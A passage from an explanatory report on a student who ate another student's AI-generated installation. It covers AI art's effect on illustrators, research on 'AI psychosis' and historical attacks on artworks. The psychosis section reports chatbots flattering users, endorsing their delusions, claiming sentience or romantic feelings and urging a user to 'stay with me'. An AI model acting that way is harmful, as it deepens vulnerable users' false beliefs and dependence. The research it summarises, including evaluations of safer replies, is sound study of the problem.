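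Sellers of stock images, ready-made pictures that companies license for advertisements and websites, compete with generators more directly. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied a marketplace that began to accept AI-generated images. The number of images for sale rose sharply afterward, while the number made without AI fell. Buyers had more choice, but human artists seem to have been crowded out. The fall isn't a direct measure of lost income, since some artists may have switched to AI or left in protest.

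Artists report larger effects in surveys. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union that includes illustrators, asked its members about AI. Of the illustrators who answered, 26% said they had lost work to it and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. In a 2025 survey by Britain's Association of Illustrators, about a third said they had lost work to AI.

These figures may well be too high, because people choose whether to answer. The Society of Authors had 787 replies from a membership of around 12,000, and someone who has just lost a commission has more reason to fill in a form about AI. If illustrators who had lost work were twice as likely to reply as the others, the 26% would correspond to a true figure of about 15%. Respondents also have to guess why a client stopped calling, and they may wrongly blame AI. Illustrators who have given up the profession are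 no longer members and don't get the survey, which biases the figures downward. The freelance data avoid most of these problems and also show losses, so the surveys are probably right that losses have occurred, but unreliable about their size.

AI companies do pay for some pictures. Getty announced a licensing deal with OpenAI in June 2026. Gould (2026) says in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that the deal raises questions about the fair treatment of artists. Getty had already launched its own generator in 2023, trained on licensed pictures, so training with permission is possible. But a single illustrator mostly can't bargain with an AI company the way an agency with hundreds of millions of pictures can. Dwyer's comparison of AI art with a tax on artists is closest to the truth for individual illustrators, who supply training pictures, lose some commissions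 and get nothing in return.

### How far this applies to Dwyer's pictures

Dwyer reportedly used ChatGPT, while most of the extraction studies are about Stable Diffusion. His installation dates from 2025, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's diffusion model with one that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. The rates in the table may not apply to the newer system, and outsiders can't check without the training set, which OpenAI hasn't published.

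Nobody is known to have tested the 160 images for copying. Near-exact copies seem unlikely, because the web can't have contained hundreds of duplicate pictures of Dwyer merging with a chatbot. Copying of parts, such as a background, is harder to rule out. A reverse image search on Dwyer's files would be a simple first check, though finding no match would be only weak evidence against copying. The white Polaroid border is a format anyone may use, not an artist's style.

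The complaint about training does apply to Dwyer's installation, as it would to any picture from ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems learned from a great many pictures by people who never agreed to this use, and the installation depended on their work even if it copied none of it. Dwyer could have avoided this by using a generator trained only on licensed pictures or by making the images himself.

The evidence on income hardly applies to Dwyer. He was showing student work in a free exhibition, and there is no report that he sold any of it or that his wall kept another student out of the show. An illustrator loses money when a magazine generates a cover it would otherwise have commissioned, but nobody would have paid an illustrator for 160 snapshots of Dwyer and his chatbot.

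## What is known about "AI psychosis", the subject of the damaged work

The 160 snapshots were about Dwyer's own experience, and his descriptions are the only public evidence of it. He told Warren about falling in love with his chatbot therapist and told Hahn that he fell into AI psychosis after working with AI for many years. In his artist's statement, he warned visitors of a growing trend "which you are not immune to".

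Neither reporter published a date for the episode, a diagnosis or any of the conversations. The artist's account is good evidence of how he understands what happened to him, but it can't show what a doctor would have concluded or how much the chatbot contributed. His warning to visitors is a more general claim, and researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence on it since 2025.

### A popular name that clinicians dispute

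Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can involve delusions (beliefs that a person keeps despite contrary evidence), hallucinations and disorganised thinking. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) use "AI-associated psychosis" for what doctors see in patients and treat "AI psychosis" as the popular label.

The idea goes back to the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that the conversations seem realistic but the technology is hard to understand, which leaves room for paranoia. Users and their relatives then began writing to him about such cases, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also credits him with the term. The press took up the subject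 in 2025. That June, Futurism, which later covered Granger's protest, ran a story on "ChatGPT psychosis", a phrase also in the title of Dwyer's installation.

Many clinicians dislike the name "AI psychosis". The reported cases mostly involve delusions, with few hallucinations and little disorganised speech, so some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions". The name also suggests that AI caused the illness, which nobody has established. People use it loosely, for mania without psychosis or for strong emotional dependence on a chatbot. Falling in love with a chatbot isn't itself a delusion, but Au Yeung and colleagues list romantic attachment among the common delusional themes when the user believes that the AI shares the feeling. Neither interview reports whether Dwyer believed this.

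A formal diagnosis would make doctors more likely to ask about chatbots and give researchers a shared definition for counting cases. But doctors can already diagnose a short psychotic episode and record chatbot use as a contributing factor, much as they record drug use. A well-known label can also change how people interpret their own experiences, so someone's use of the term is weak evidence of what a clinician would have found.

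### How a chatbot could strengthen a false belief

The proposed mechanism starts with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter users. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe. This training therefore rewards chatbots for agreeing with users, even when the users are wrong.

Suppose a user mentions an odd idea and the chatbot treats it as promising. Encouraged, the user returns with more detail, which the chatbot builds into a fuller story. The user now talks less to friends who might have objected. The chatbot also receives the earlier conversation with each new message, so its past agreement helps shape its next answer. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) divides this progression into four phases, from ordinary use through early delusions and fixed beliefs to acting on them.

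*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that even a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence can end up confident in something false. Suppose a user gives an idea a 10% chance of being true, and assumes the chatbot would agree with 80% of true ideas but only 20% of false ones. Each agreement should then multiply the odds by four, raising the user's confidence to 31% after one agreement, 64% after two and 88% after three. But if the chatbot actually agrees with almost everything, its agreement is almost no evidence that the idea is true, and the user has reasoned correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot.

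The rival explanation is that people who are already becoming ill turn to chatbots. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and want to discuss a strange idea in the middle of the night, when only a chatbot is available. Delusions have also long involved the technology of their time. A classic 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. On this view, a chatbot supplies the subject of a delusion that would have developed anyway.

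Both accounts could be partly right. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. If so, a chatbot could worsen an illness or bring it on sooner without being its only cause.

### What doctors have seen in individual patients

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published one of the first detailed clinical cases. Their patient was a 26-year-old medical professional who had no history of psychosis but took a prescribed stimulant. After about 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, whether her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. The chatbot first warned that it could never replace him. As she kept pressing, it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging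 and later said, "You're not crazy." She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours. Her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week.

She relapsed three months later, when she was off the antipsychotic, back on the stimulant and short of sleep after a flight. By then ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The first episode is strong evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion as it forms, but the second suggests that this patient could become ill with little encouragement from one.

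The causes are just as hard to separate in other cases. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had exchanged thousands of messages with it over three months, but when she arrived at hospital she also had a fever and had not slept for a week. The 19-year-old man in Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, fits the rival explanation better, because he already had a diagnosis of first-episode psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot.

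A chatbot can do harm even when something else started the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose mania came from drugs. His chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Case reports like this can't show how common the problem is, because doctors write up the striking cases.

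### What hospital records add

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their mental illness worse, most often through delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

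A larger American study focused on psychosis. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes on 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people, or about one in 7,700, with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use had apparently worsened.

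Of the 28, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 psychotic patients who used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. The two groups were of similar age, so younger people's greater use of chatbots doesn't fully explain the difference. Early psychosis may be when a chatbot's agreement does the most harm, and also when people most want to talk to one.

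The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and set off new symptoms in only three who had been healthy. In six others, AI had become the subject of the delusion, and one patient fitted no category. Most of the 28 had received psychiatric treatment before, though not necessarily for psychosis. This better fits a chatbot worsening a developing illness than making healthy people ill, but the three possible exceptions are reason enough to take Dwyer's "not immune" remark seriously.

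Both studies probably missed many cases, because they could include only patients whose clinicians had mentioned AI in their notes. Østergaard, who led the Danish research, thinks the cases identified are only "the tip of the iceberg". The number of Danish notes describing possible harm rose over time, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but far more people were using chatbots by then. The records therefore give only limited support to Dwyer's phrase "a growing trend".

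### What users report, and what their chat logs contain

Much of the more detailed evidence comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of the group's reports, about half from users and half from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. The most common reasons for using the chatbot were companionship (20%), creativity or leisure (19.5%) and emotional support (18.4%), so Dwyer's use of a chatbot for both art and therapy was not unusual compared with these cases.

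Only 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about one, so this figure doesn't show that most of these people had been well. Among people reporting on themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier diagnosis, though only 8% mentioned a psychotic disorder. People also chose whether to report, so the survey can't show how often chatbot users become ill.

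Chat logs are better evidence because they preserve what each side wrote. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them, many of them from the same support group. An AI system, which agreed with human judges on about 78% of a test sample, labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as implying that the chatbot was sentient.

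The romantic exchanges are the most relevant to Dwyer's story. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest itself within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This may be because romance keeps people talking, or because people who are already deeply involved talk more about romance.

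Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same collection of logs to test the two explanations against each other. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an influence that fades:

influence after *t* turns = starting strength × ½^(*t* ÷ half-life)

Users tended to start bursts of delusional talk, which the chatbots then tended to prolong. A user's message has a strong initial influence on the chatbot (5.68 on the model's scale), but its half-life is only 0.46 turns. A chatbot's message has a weaker initial influence on the user (1.25), with a half-life of 0.81 turns. The user's influence is still larger after one turn (1.26 to 0.53), but the chatbot's is slightly larger after three (0.10 to 0.06). The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasts longest, falling from 1.25 to about 0.55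 after three turns.

The model fitted the logs much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. That counts against the view that chatbots merely echo a delusion, but doesn't disprove it, because a chatbot that elaborates on a user's hints may only be saying what the user would have said later anyway. An experiment could distinguish the two possibilities, but it would require deliberately encouraging people's delusions, which would be unethical.

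### Half a million people a week?

For an idea of scale, most writers turn to the company with the most users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, as the technology ethicist Irina Raicu noted. The calculation is short:

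800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

Small detection errors can change the estimate a lot. If 240,000 users showed such signs, and OpenAI's system flagged all of them plus four in every 10,000 other users by mistake, it would produce the same total of 560,000, including about 320,000 false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The system could also miss people whose messages seem ordinary.

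Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so if a service's 800 million users resembled the general population, well over two million of them would have it. The 560,000 figure is best read as a rough estimate of how many people may be in a fragile state while talking to a chatbot, which is reason enough to care how it answers them.

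Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two figures measure different things. Over more than three years, the hospital counted patients whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened, while OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in one week, whatever the cause. The Danish figure of 38 in 54,000 is also 0.07%, but only by coincidence.

### What newer models and safeguards have changed

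Researchers can't ethically experiment on vulnerable people, so some test the chatbots instead. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues ran scripted conversations with several models and found that all of them reinforced delusions to some degree. On average, the models suggested getting help in only about 40% of the turns where it would have been appropriate. Such tests don't measure how a chatbot's answers affect a person.

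Many of the worst reported cases involve GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made it too sycophantic, and that same month ChatGPT became able to draw on a user's earlier chats. In the reports in Morrin's survey that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September of that year. The timing suggests these changes may have contributed, but the number of users was also growing and the press had started to cover the subject.

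OpenAI's October changes included better access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks and the transfer of sensitive conversations to safer models. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. The update scored 92% on OpenAI's own deliberately hard test, up from 27% for the August version. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers.

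Independent tests also show an improvement. Graders in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told a simulated user to "stay with me", while GPT-5 seemed to understand "its position as a machine". But one grader found GPT-5 redirecting a user and reinforcing the delusion in the same sentence.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used conversations from real users instead of an invented one. They gave newer models 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and scored what each model wrote next.

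| Replies from | Delusional content | Claims of a bond with the user |
|---|---|---|
| The original chats | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |

The original chats are a poor baseline because the researchers had picked out stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly. Even GPT-4o did much better when they ran it again. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o's 50.3% with GPT-5.4's 15.6%, which is still a large improvement. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did much worse than either. Newer or larger models weren't reliably safer. For example, GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%.

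A simpler safeguard, adjusting the chatbot's replies to a running score of how delusional the user sounds, may also help. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study with simulated users, delusion-related language grew much less with this adjustment.

Long conversations remain a weak point, although OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult ones. *DelusionEval* found that failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. Its main test used no more than 20 messages, while people in Morrin's survey who reported how long they had used a chatbot had typically used one for a year. The percentages in the table may therefore be too low for the people most at risk.

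## Earlier attacks on artworks and their effect on public opinion

The Alaska Current reported that Granger called eating Dwyer's pictures both a protest and performance art. He said it was performance art because he "needed something that would elicit a reaction". Artists have damaged other artists' work for similar reasons for decades, including one who earned a place in art history and another who went to prison.

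### An erasure with permission

In 1953 Robert Rauschenberg, a young artist in New York, wanted to make a drawing with an eraser. He tried rubbing out his own drawings, didn't like the results, and decided he needed one by an artist whose work everyone accepted as art. Willem de Kooning, a leading painter in the city, reluctantly gave him one. The result, "Erased de Kooning Drawing", is a smudged sheet of paper in a thin gold frame, with an inscription that identifies whose drawing it was and who erased it. SFMOMA, the San Francisco museum that owns the work, argued in a 2013 essay that it makes little sense without the story of how Rauschenberg made it.

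Rauschenberg said de Kooning agreed because he understood the idea and didn't want to get in another artist's way. But de Kooning became angry when Rauschenberg began to show the sheet in public, because he thought the matter should have stayed between the two of them. In 1978 he confirmed giving Rauschenberg the drawing, but said he couldn't remember whether he had known what it was for, and called the project "sort of a corny idea". Either way, he handed over the drawing himself, while Dwyer learned of the destruction only afterwards.

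The critic Leo Steinberg once asked Rauschenberg whether he would have erased a Rembrandt, and he said no. Steinberg thought this was because nobody can replace a Rembrandt, whereas de Kooning was alive and producing many drawings. Granger's target was also replaceable, since Dwyer was alive and presumably had his files. But Rauschenberg had de Kooning's permission, and Granger did not have Dwyer's.

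An artist can also attack a picture without touching the original. In 1919 Duchamp drew a moustache and goatee on a cheap reproduction of the Mona Lisa and gave it a rude title. The method suits a protest against AI images particularly well, because one printout of such an image is as good as another.

### Three artists who didn't ask

Jubal Brown was close to Granger in age, occupation and method. In 1996 Brown, a 22-year-old student at the Ontario College of Art and Design, vomited red on a Raoul Dufy painting in Toronto. Six months later he vomited blue on a Piet Mondrian painting at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, having eaten blue gelatin and cake icing beforehand. He was planning a third attack in yellow. He called the paintings "stale, obedient, lifeless crusts", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Art Student ‘Projects’ His Opinions*.

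The museums didn't at first realise that Brown's attacks were criticism. A spokesman in New York called the one there "a fluke", and the Toronto museum recognised the Dufy attack as deliberate only after the Mondrian one. Granger's act was easier to understand, partly because he told the police his reason. Neither of the paintings Brown attacked suffered permanent damage, and he had not been arrested when the newspaper ran the story. *Protest throws up an art form* (Usborne, 1996) reported that his college called his behaviour "reprehensible in the extreme" but didn't recommend suspending him, because he had acted as a private citizen. The University of Alaska Fairbanks could hardly have applied that reasoning to Granger, a student who damaged another student's work in the university's own gallery.

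Alexander Brener, a Russian performance artist, fared much worse after he sprayed a green dollar sign on Kazimir Malevich's "Suprematism (White Cross)" at the Stedelijk Museum in Amsterdam in 1997 to protest the commercialisation of art. *Alexander Brenner Trial Report* (Benson, 1997) describes the hearing, where Brener told the judges that his act was "a deed of art" and had nothing to do with violence. One judge asked whether he thought people could damage art but nothing else. The audience laughed when his lawyer argued that the restorers had lowered the painting's value by cleaning off the dollar sign.

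The prosecutor argued instead that Brener's profession called for a heavier punishment, because an artist "knows what he's doing". He also said that the painting was irreplaceable and put the damage at up to three million guilders. The museum had recently removed the painting's varnish, so the green paint had soaked into the cracks. Wood's *A Futurist Ark* gives the sentence as four months in prison, while other accounts give ten. Part of a longer sentence may have been suspended, which would explain some of the difference.

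Brener had defenders, including Giancarlo Politi, the editor of the magazine Flash Art, who called the attack "the creative gesture of an artist" and said he would have prosecuted the museum for failing to protect the painting. The artist Rainer Ganahl, a friend of Brener's, disagreed in *Brener & Flash Art* (1997). He pointed out that the painting was a strange target for a protest about money because it belonged to a public museum and was permanently off the market. He thought the attack had mainly made Brener famous and would lead museums to put up barriers. Ganahl had earlier talked Brener out of attacking a museum in New York by describing American jails, after other arguments failed.

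Politi and Ganahl were arguing partly about whether the attack was art. The answer matters less than they seemed to think, because even a good performance can destroy someone else's property. In 1988, the Canadian performance artist Istvan Kantor sprayed his own blood between two Picassos. Most major museums have banned him, but he also won one of Canada's highest art prizes in 2004, according to the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2007).

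Máximo Caminero's reasoning was the most like Granger's. In February 2014 Caminero, a Miami artist, smashed one of 16 vases in an installation by the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei at the Pérez Art Museum Miami to protest what he saw as the museum's neglect of local artists. Ai didn't decide whom the museum exhibited, just as Dwyer didn't write the university's AI policy. Caminero said he was inspired by photographs in the same show of Ai dropping an ancient urn, though Ai owned that urn.

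Police valued the vase at $1 million so that they could process the charge, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Artist apologizes for smashing Weiwei vase* (2014). Caminero pleaded guilty to criminal mischief and agreed to pay an insurer $10,000 in restitution, serve 18 months' probation and do 100 hours of community service, according to CBS Miami's *Florida Artist Guilty In Museum Vase-Smashing*. He was barred from the museum during his probation, according to Local 10's *Man who broke art museum vase pleads guilty* (2014). Two days after the attack, he apologised and said he had no right to break Ai's work. Granger, by contrast, was still telling the student senate a week after his protest that it had been necessary.

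### A banana, a wall and the Eggheads

The best-known eaten artwork is Maurizio Cattelan's "Comedian" (2019), a banana taped to a wall. Buyers get a certificate and instructions, and can replace the banana whenever they like. At the Art Basel fair in Miami Beach in December 2019, the performance artist David Datuna ate the banana on display and called his act "Hungry Artist". The gallery put up a new one the same day and took no legal action. In 2023, a student ate the banana when the work was shown in Seoul and taped the peel back on the wall. He said he had skipped breakfast.

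Rehs Galleries' *When Protest Becomes Criminal* (2026) compares these incidents with the one in Fairbanks and notes that Dwyer's work, unlike Cattelan's, was not edible. A more important difference is that Cattelan designed "Comedian" so that the banana could be replaced. Dwyer's pictures also turned out to be easy to replace, but he had not made replacement part of the work.

Later at the same fair, after the fair had taken the banana down, Roderick Webber wrote in lipstick on the bare wall where it had hung. His misspelled message said that Jeffrey Epstein "didn't kill himself". He refused a plea deal, and the State of Florida dismissed the case. Webber told WSVN, a Miami television station, that the judge had obviously decided his writing was art. A dismissal by the state doesn't show that, just as the dismissal in Fairbanks doesn't show that Granger had a right to eat the pictures.

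Three people were accused of painting slogans, including "Divest", on Robert Arneson's "Egghead" sculptures at the University of California, Davis, during a 2024 protest about the war in Gaza. They faced felony charges of vandalism and conspiracy. The director of the campus art museum suggested that they pay restitution, do community service and watch a documentary about the sculptures. The defendants paid $4,203.28 for the restoration, did more than 12 hours of service each and watched the film, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judge Dismisses Charges in UC Davis Vandalism Case in Interest of Justice*.

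Judge Sonia Cortés dismissed the Davis case on 14 October 2025, noting that the victims didn't want a traditional prosecution. District Attorney Jeff Reisig complained that the university had asked for a prosecution and then recommended against a conviction, which he called "a dangerous precedent", as Davis Vanguard's *Reisig Complains about Judge’s Dismissal of Charges against UCD Protesters* reports. Dwyer's wishes had a similar influence in Fairbanks, but the prosecutors there agreed with them.

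| Case | Consent | Stated reason | Could anyone replace the work? | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauschenberg, 1953 | Yes | To draw with an eraser | No | None |
| Brown, 1996 | No | The paintings were lifeless | No, but both survived undamaged | No arrest at the time of the reports |
| Brener, 1997 | No | Commercialisation of art | No, but restorers removed the paint | Prison |
| Caminero, 2014 | No | Neglect of local artists | No | Probation, community service, $10,000 |
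| Datuna, 2019 | No | Performance art | Yes, the same day | None |
| Webber, 2019 | No | A message about Epstein, which he called art | He damaged only a wall | Case dismissed |
| UC Davis, 2024 | No | Protest about the war in Gaza | No, but restorers repaired the sculptures | Case dismissed after $4,203.28 |
| Granger, 2026 | No | AI art and the university's AI policy | Yes, within three days | Charge dropped after $220 |

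Granger destroyed more than a third of an installation and has no conviction. People who attack famous works often fare worse, even when the damage is slight. In 2022 a Dutch court gave two climate protesters two months in prison, half of it conditional, after one glued his head to Vermeer's "Girl with a Pearl Earring" and the other filmed it. Glass protected the painting, and only the frame and the surrounding panelling were damaged, according to NL Times' *Protestors in Girl with a Pearl Earring vandalism convicted* (2022). Center for Art Law's *Mark Rothko Vandal Sentenced* (2012) reports that a man who wrote on a Rothko painting at Tate Modern in London was sentenced to two years in prison. These cases come from several countries and are mostly ones that made headlines, so they can't establish a typical penalty.

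### What was unusual in Fairbanks

Most of these people attacked the work of far more famous artists. Malevich and Mondrian were long dead, and Ai had an international reputation that one broken vase couldn't hurt. Granger, however, attacked the work of another student at his own university, which makes his act harder to see as the challenge to a powerful institution that he intended.

Granger's $220 was also a small sum. Caminero's restitution was about 45 times as much, and the payment in Davis was about 19 times as much. But money is a poor measure of what a student loses when somebody tears up a personal work.

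Granger also differed from the earlier attackers in objecting to how the pictures were made. Brown disliked the paintings themselves, Brener disliked what the art market had done to Malevich, and Caminero was angry with a museum. If Dwyer had painted the same 160 images by hand, Granger would presumably have left them alone.

People had defaced things to protest against AI before Granger, although eating AI art may have been new. ARTnews, in an article that updown.ru reposted, wrote that Granger had found a way to fight AI art that "no one else seems to have thought of". In autumn 2025, New Yorkers scrawled hostile messages on subway advertisements for Friend, an AI companion worn as a pendant. Those advertisements were a much more direct target than Dwyer's wall, because the company had paid for them to sell its own product. The ARTnews page also links to a story about an artist who secretly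 hung an AI work in a Welsh museum, destroying nothing, and called it "Participation Without Permission".

### Whether extreme protests lose support

Granger wanted a reaction, and the protest drew what Alaska Public Media described as "countless social media posts". Psychologists have studied whether this sort of attention helps a cause, but mostly with other causes.

For *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people considered more and less extreme protests. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and the extreme tactics included blocking roads and vandalising property. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. In all six, people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five they also supported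 its central cause less.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Activist's Dilemma*, such protests lose support because observers judge the act immoral, feel less emotional connection to the protesters, and stop seeing them as people like themselves. This happened even when observers shared the protesters' politics. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who blocked traffic. People who dislike AI art may therefore also have disliked what Granger did.

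In a pilot study of 121 activists, however, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally believed that such tactics would win public support. The researchers suggest that protesters explain themselves during the protest, for example with signs, so that onlookers don't just see bad behaviour. Granger gave no explanation while he was eating, and many people who saw the headlines probably never read the interview he gave afterwards.

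James Ozden, who studies protest movements, has a good objection to applying these results directly. Everyone in an experiment reads about the protest, whereas in real life a quiet protest may reach almost nobody. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, argues that extreme protests get much more coverage, which could make up for a weaker effect on each person. Roughly:

total change in support = people reached × average change per person

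If a student with a placard wins over 4% of the 500 people who pass, the cause gains 20 supporters. If a million people hear about the eaten pictures, a net shift of just 0.1% gains or loses the cause 1,000 supporters, depending on its direction. Wide coverage helps only if the average reaction is favourable, so Ozden's objection is no defence of a protest that puts off more people than it persuades.

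Surveys suggest that disruptive climate protests may reduce support for their cause. In November 2022, after protesters had thrown soup at van Gogh's "Sunflowers" in London, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans about tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging art. About 46% said these tactics made them less supportive of efforts to address climate change, and 13% said they made them more supportive. But people aren't good at judging what has changed their minds, and some may have just been expressing annoyance with the protesters.

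### How more moderate groups can gain

An unpopular protest can still help other people who share its cause. The more extreme part of a movement, which sociologists call its radical flank, could damage the moderates' reputation by association or make them look reasonable by comparison.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same. In the climate experiment, some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

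| Support for the moderate group | After a peaceful group | After an extreme group | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Climate experiment | 69.31 | 73.15 | 0.14 |

The two experiments used different scales, but their effect sizes (calculated here from the averages and the spread of the answers) are almost identical and very small. In the climate experiment, people were also slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. The effect came mainly from tactics, since extreme aims did little to change support for the moderates.

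In the animal rights experiment, extreme tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Support for the wider cause didn't measurably change in either experiment, whereas *The activist's dilemma* found that it usually fell. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour the moderates, because participants read about the two groups one right after the other. With a longer gap, people might remember only that activists for the cause used extreme tactics.

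*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports a less consistent pattern. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a protest movement that was peaceful, violent, or mostly peaceful with a radical flank. In the British experiment, 485 people read about a campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and the radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the American experiment, where 455 people read about opposition to fracking, the radical flank instead reduced support for the radicals, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

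Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53% within two weeks. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But a United Nations climate summit took place at the same time, and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news about both events, so the protest may not explain the whole rise.

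### Why AI art may be different

None of these experiments concerned AI, and their results may not apply to Granger. The moderates' advantage depends on people seeing them as a separate group from the radicals. Granger ate the pictures and then asked the student senate for stricter rules, so some listeners may have held the protest against his request. Other students or artists who wanted the same rules were better placed to benefit from his protest.

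The choice of victim may also affect public opinion. Climate protesters usually target companies, museums or paintings behind glass, while Granger targeted a student who had made the work about a painful period of his own life. If people turn against protests they think are immoral, an identifiable victim should make the reaction worse. But chewing up small pictures is much milder than throwing stones at cars, and many people found it funny. A mild, funny act might put fewer people off and also do less to make anyone else look moderate by comparison.

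Public opinion on AI art is newer than opinion on climate change or abortion. The Stanford researchers think extreme protests are unlikely to change views on causes with a long history of moral debate. Views on AI art may therefore be easier to change, in either direction. The label experiments also suggest that many people already think less of AI art, which gave Granger a more sympathetic audience than most radical protesters have.

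The experiments also measure support among the general public, which Granger didn't necessarily need. He was objecting to one university's policy, and a department can change its rules without national public support. Feinberg and colleagues accept that extreme protests can put pressure on institutions even while they lose public support. For a campus protest, that pressure may matter more than strangers' opinions of the video.

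## How the university and other art schools responded

The University of Alaska Fairbanks did not ban AI art after the protest. A week after Granger ate the pictures, the student government asked the art department to consider stricter rules. In its current policy, dated February 2026, the department shares some of the critics' worries about AI but doesn't forbid students anything, and it defends the gallery as a place for experiments.

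### The rules Granger was protesting against

In January 2026 the College of Liberal Arts had no single rule on AI. Hahn reported that policies differed between departments and that teachers decided what to allow in their own classes. She told Alaska Public Media that every teacher had an AI policy, and that in the past year many had moved from forbidding AI to allowing it if students cite it. Hahn was speaking from what she had seen as a journalism student with a minor in art, not from a survey.

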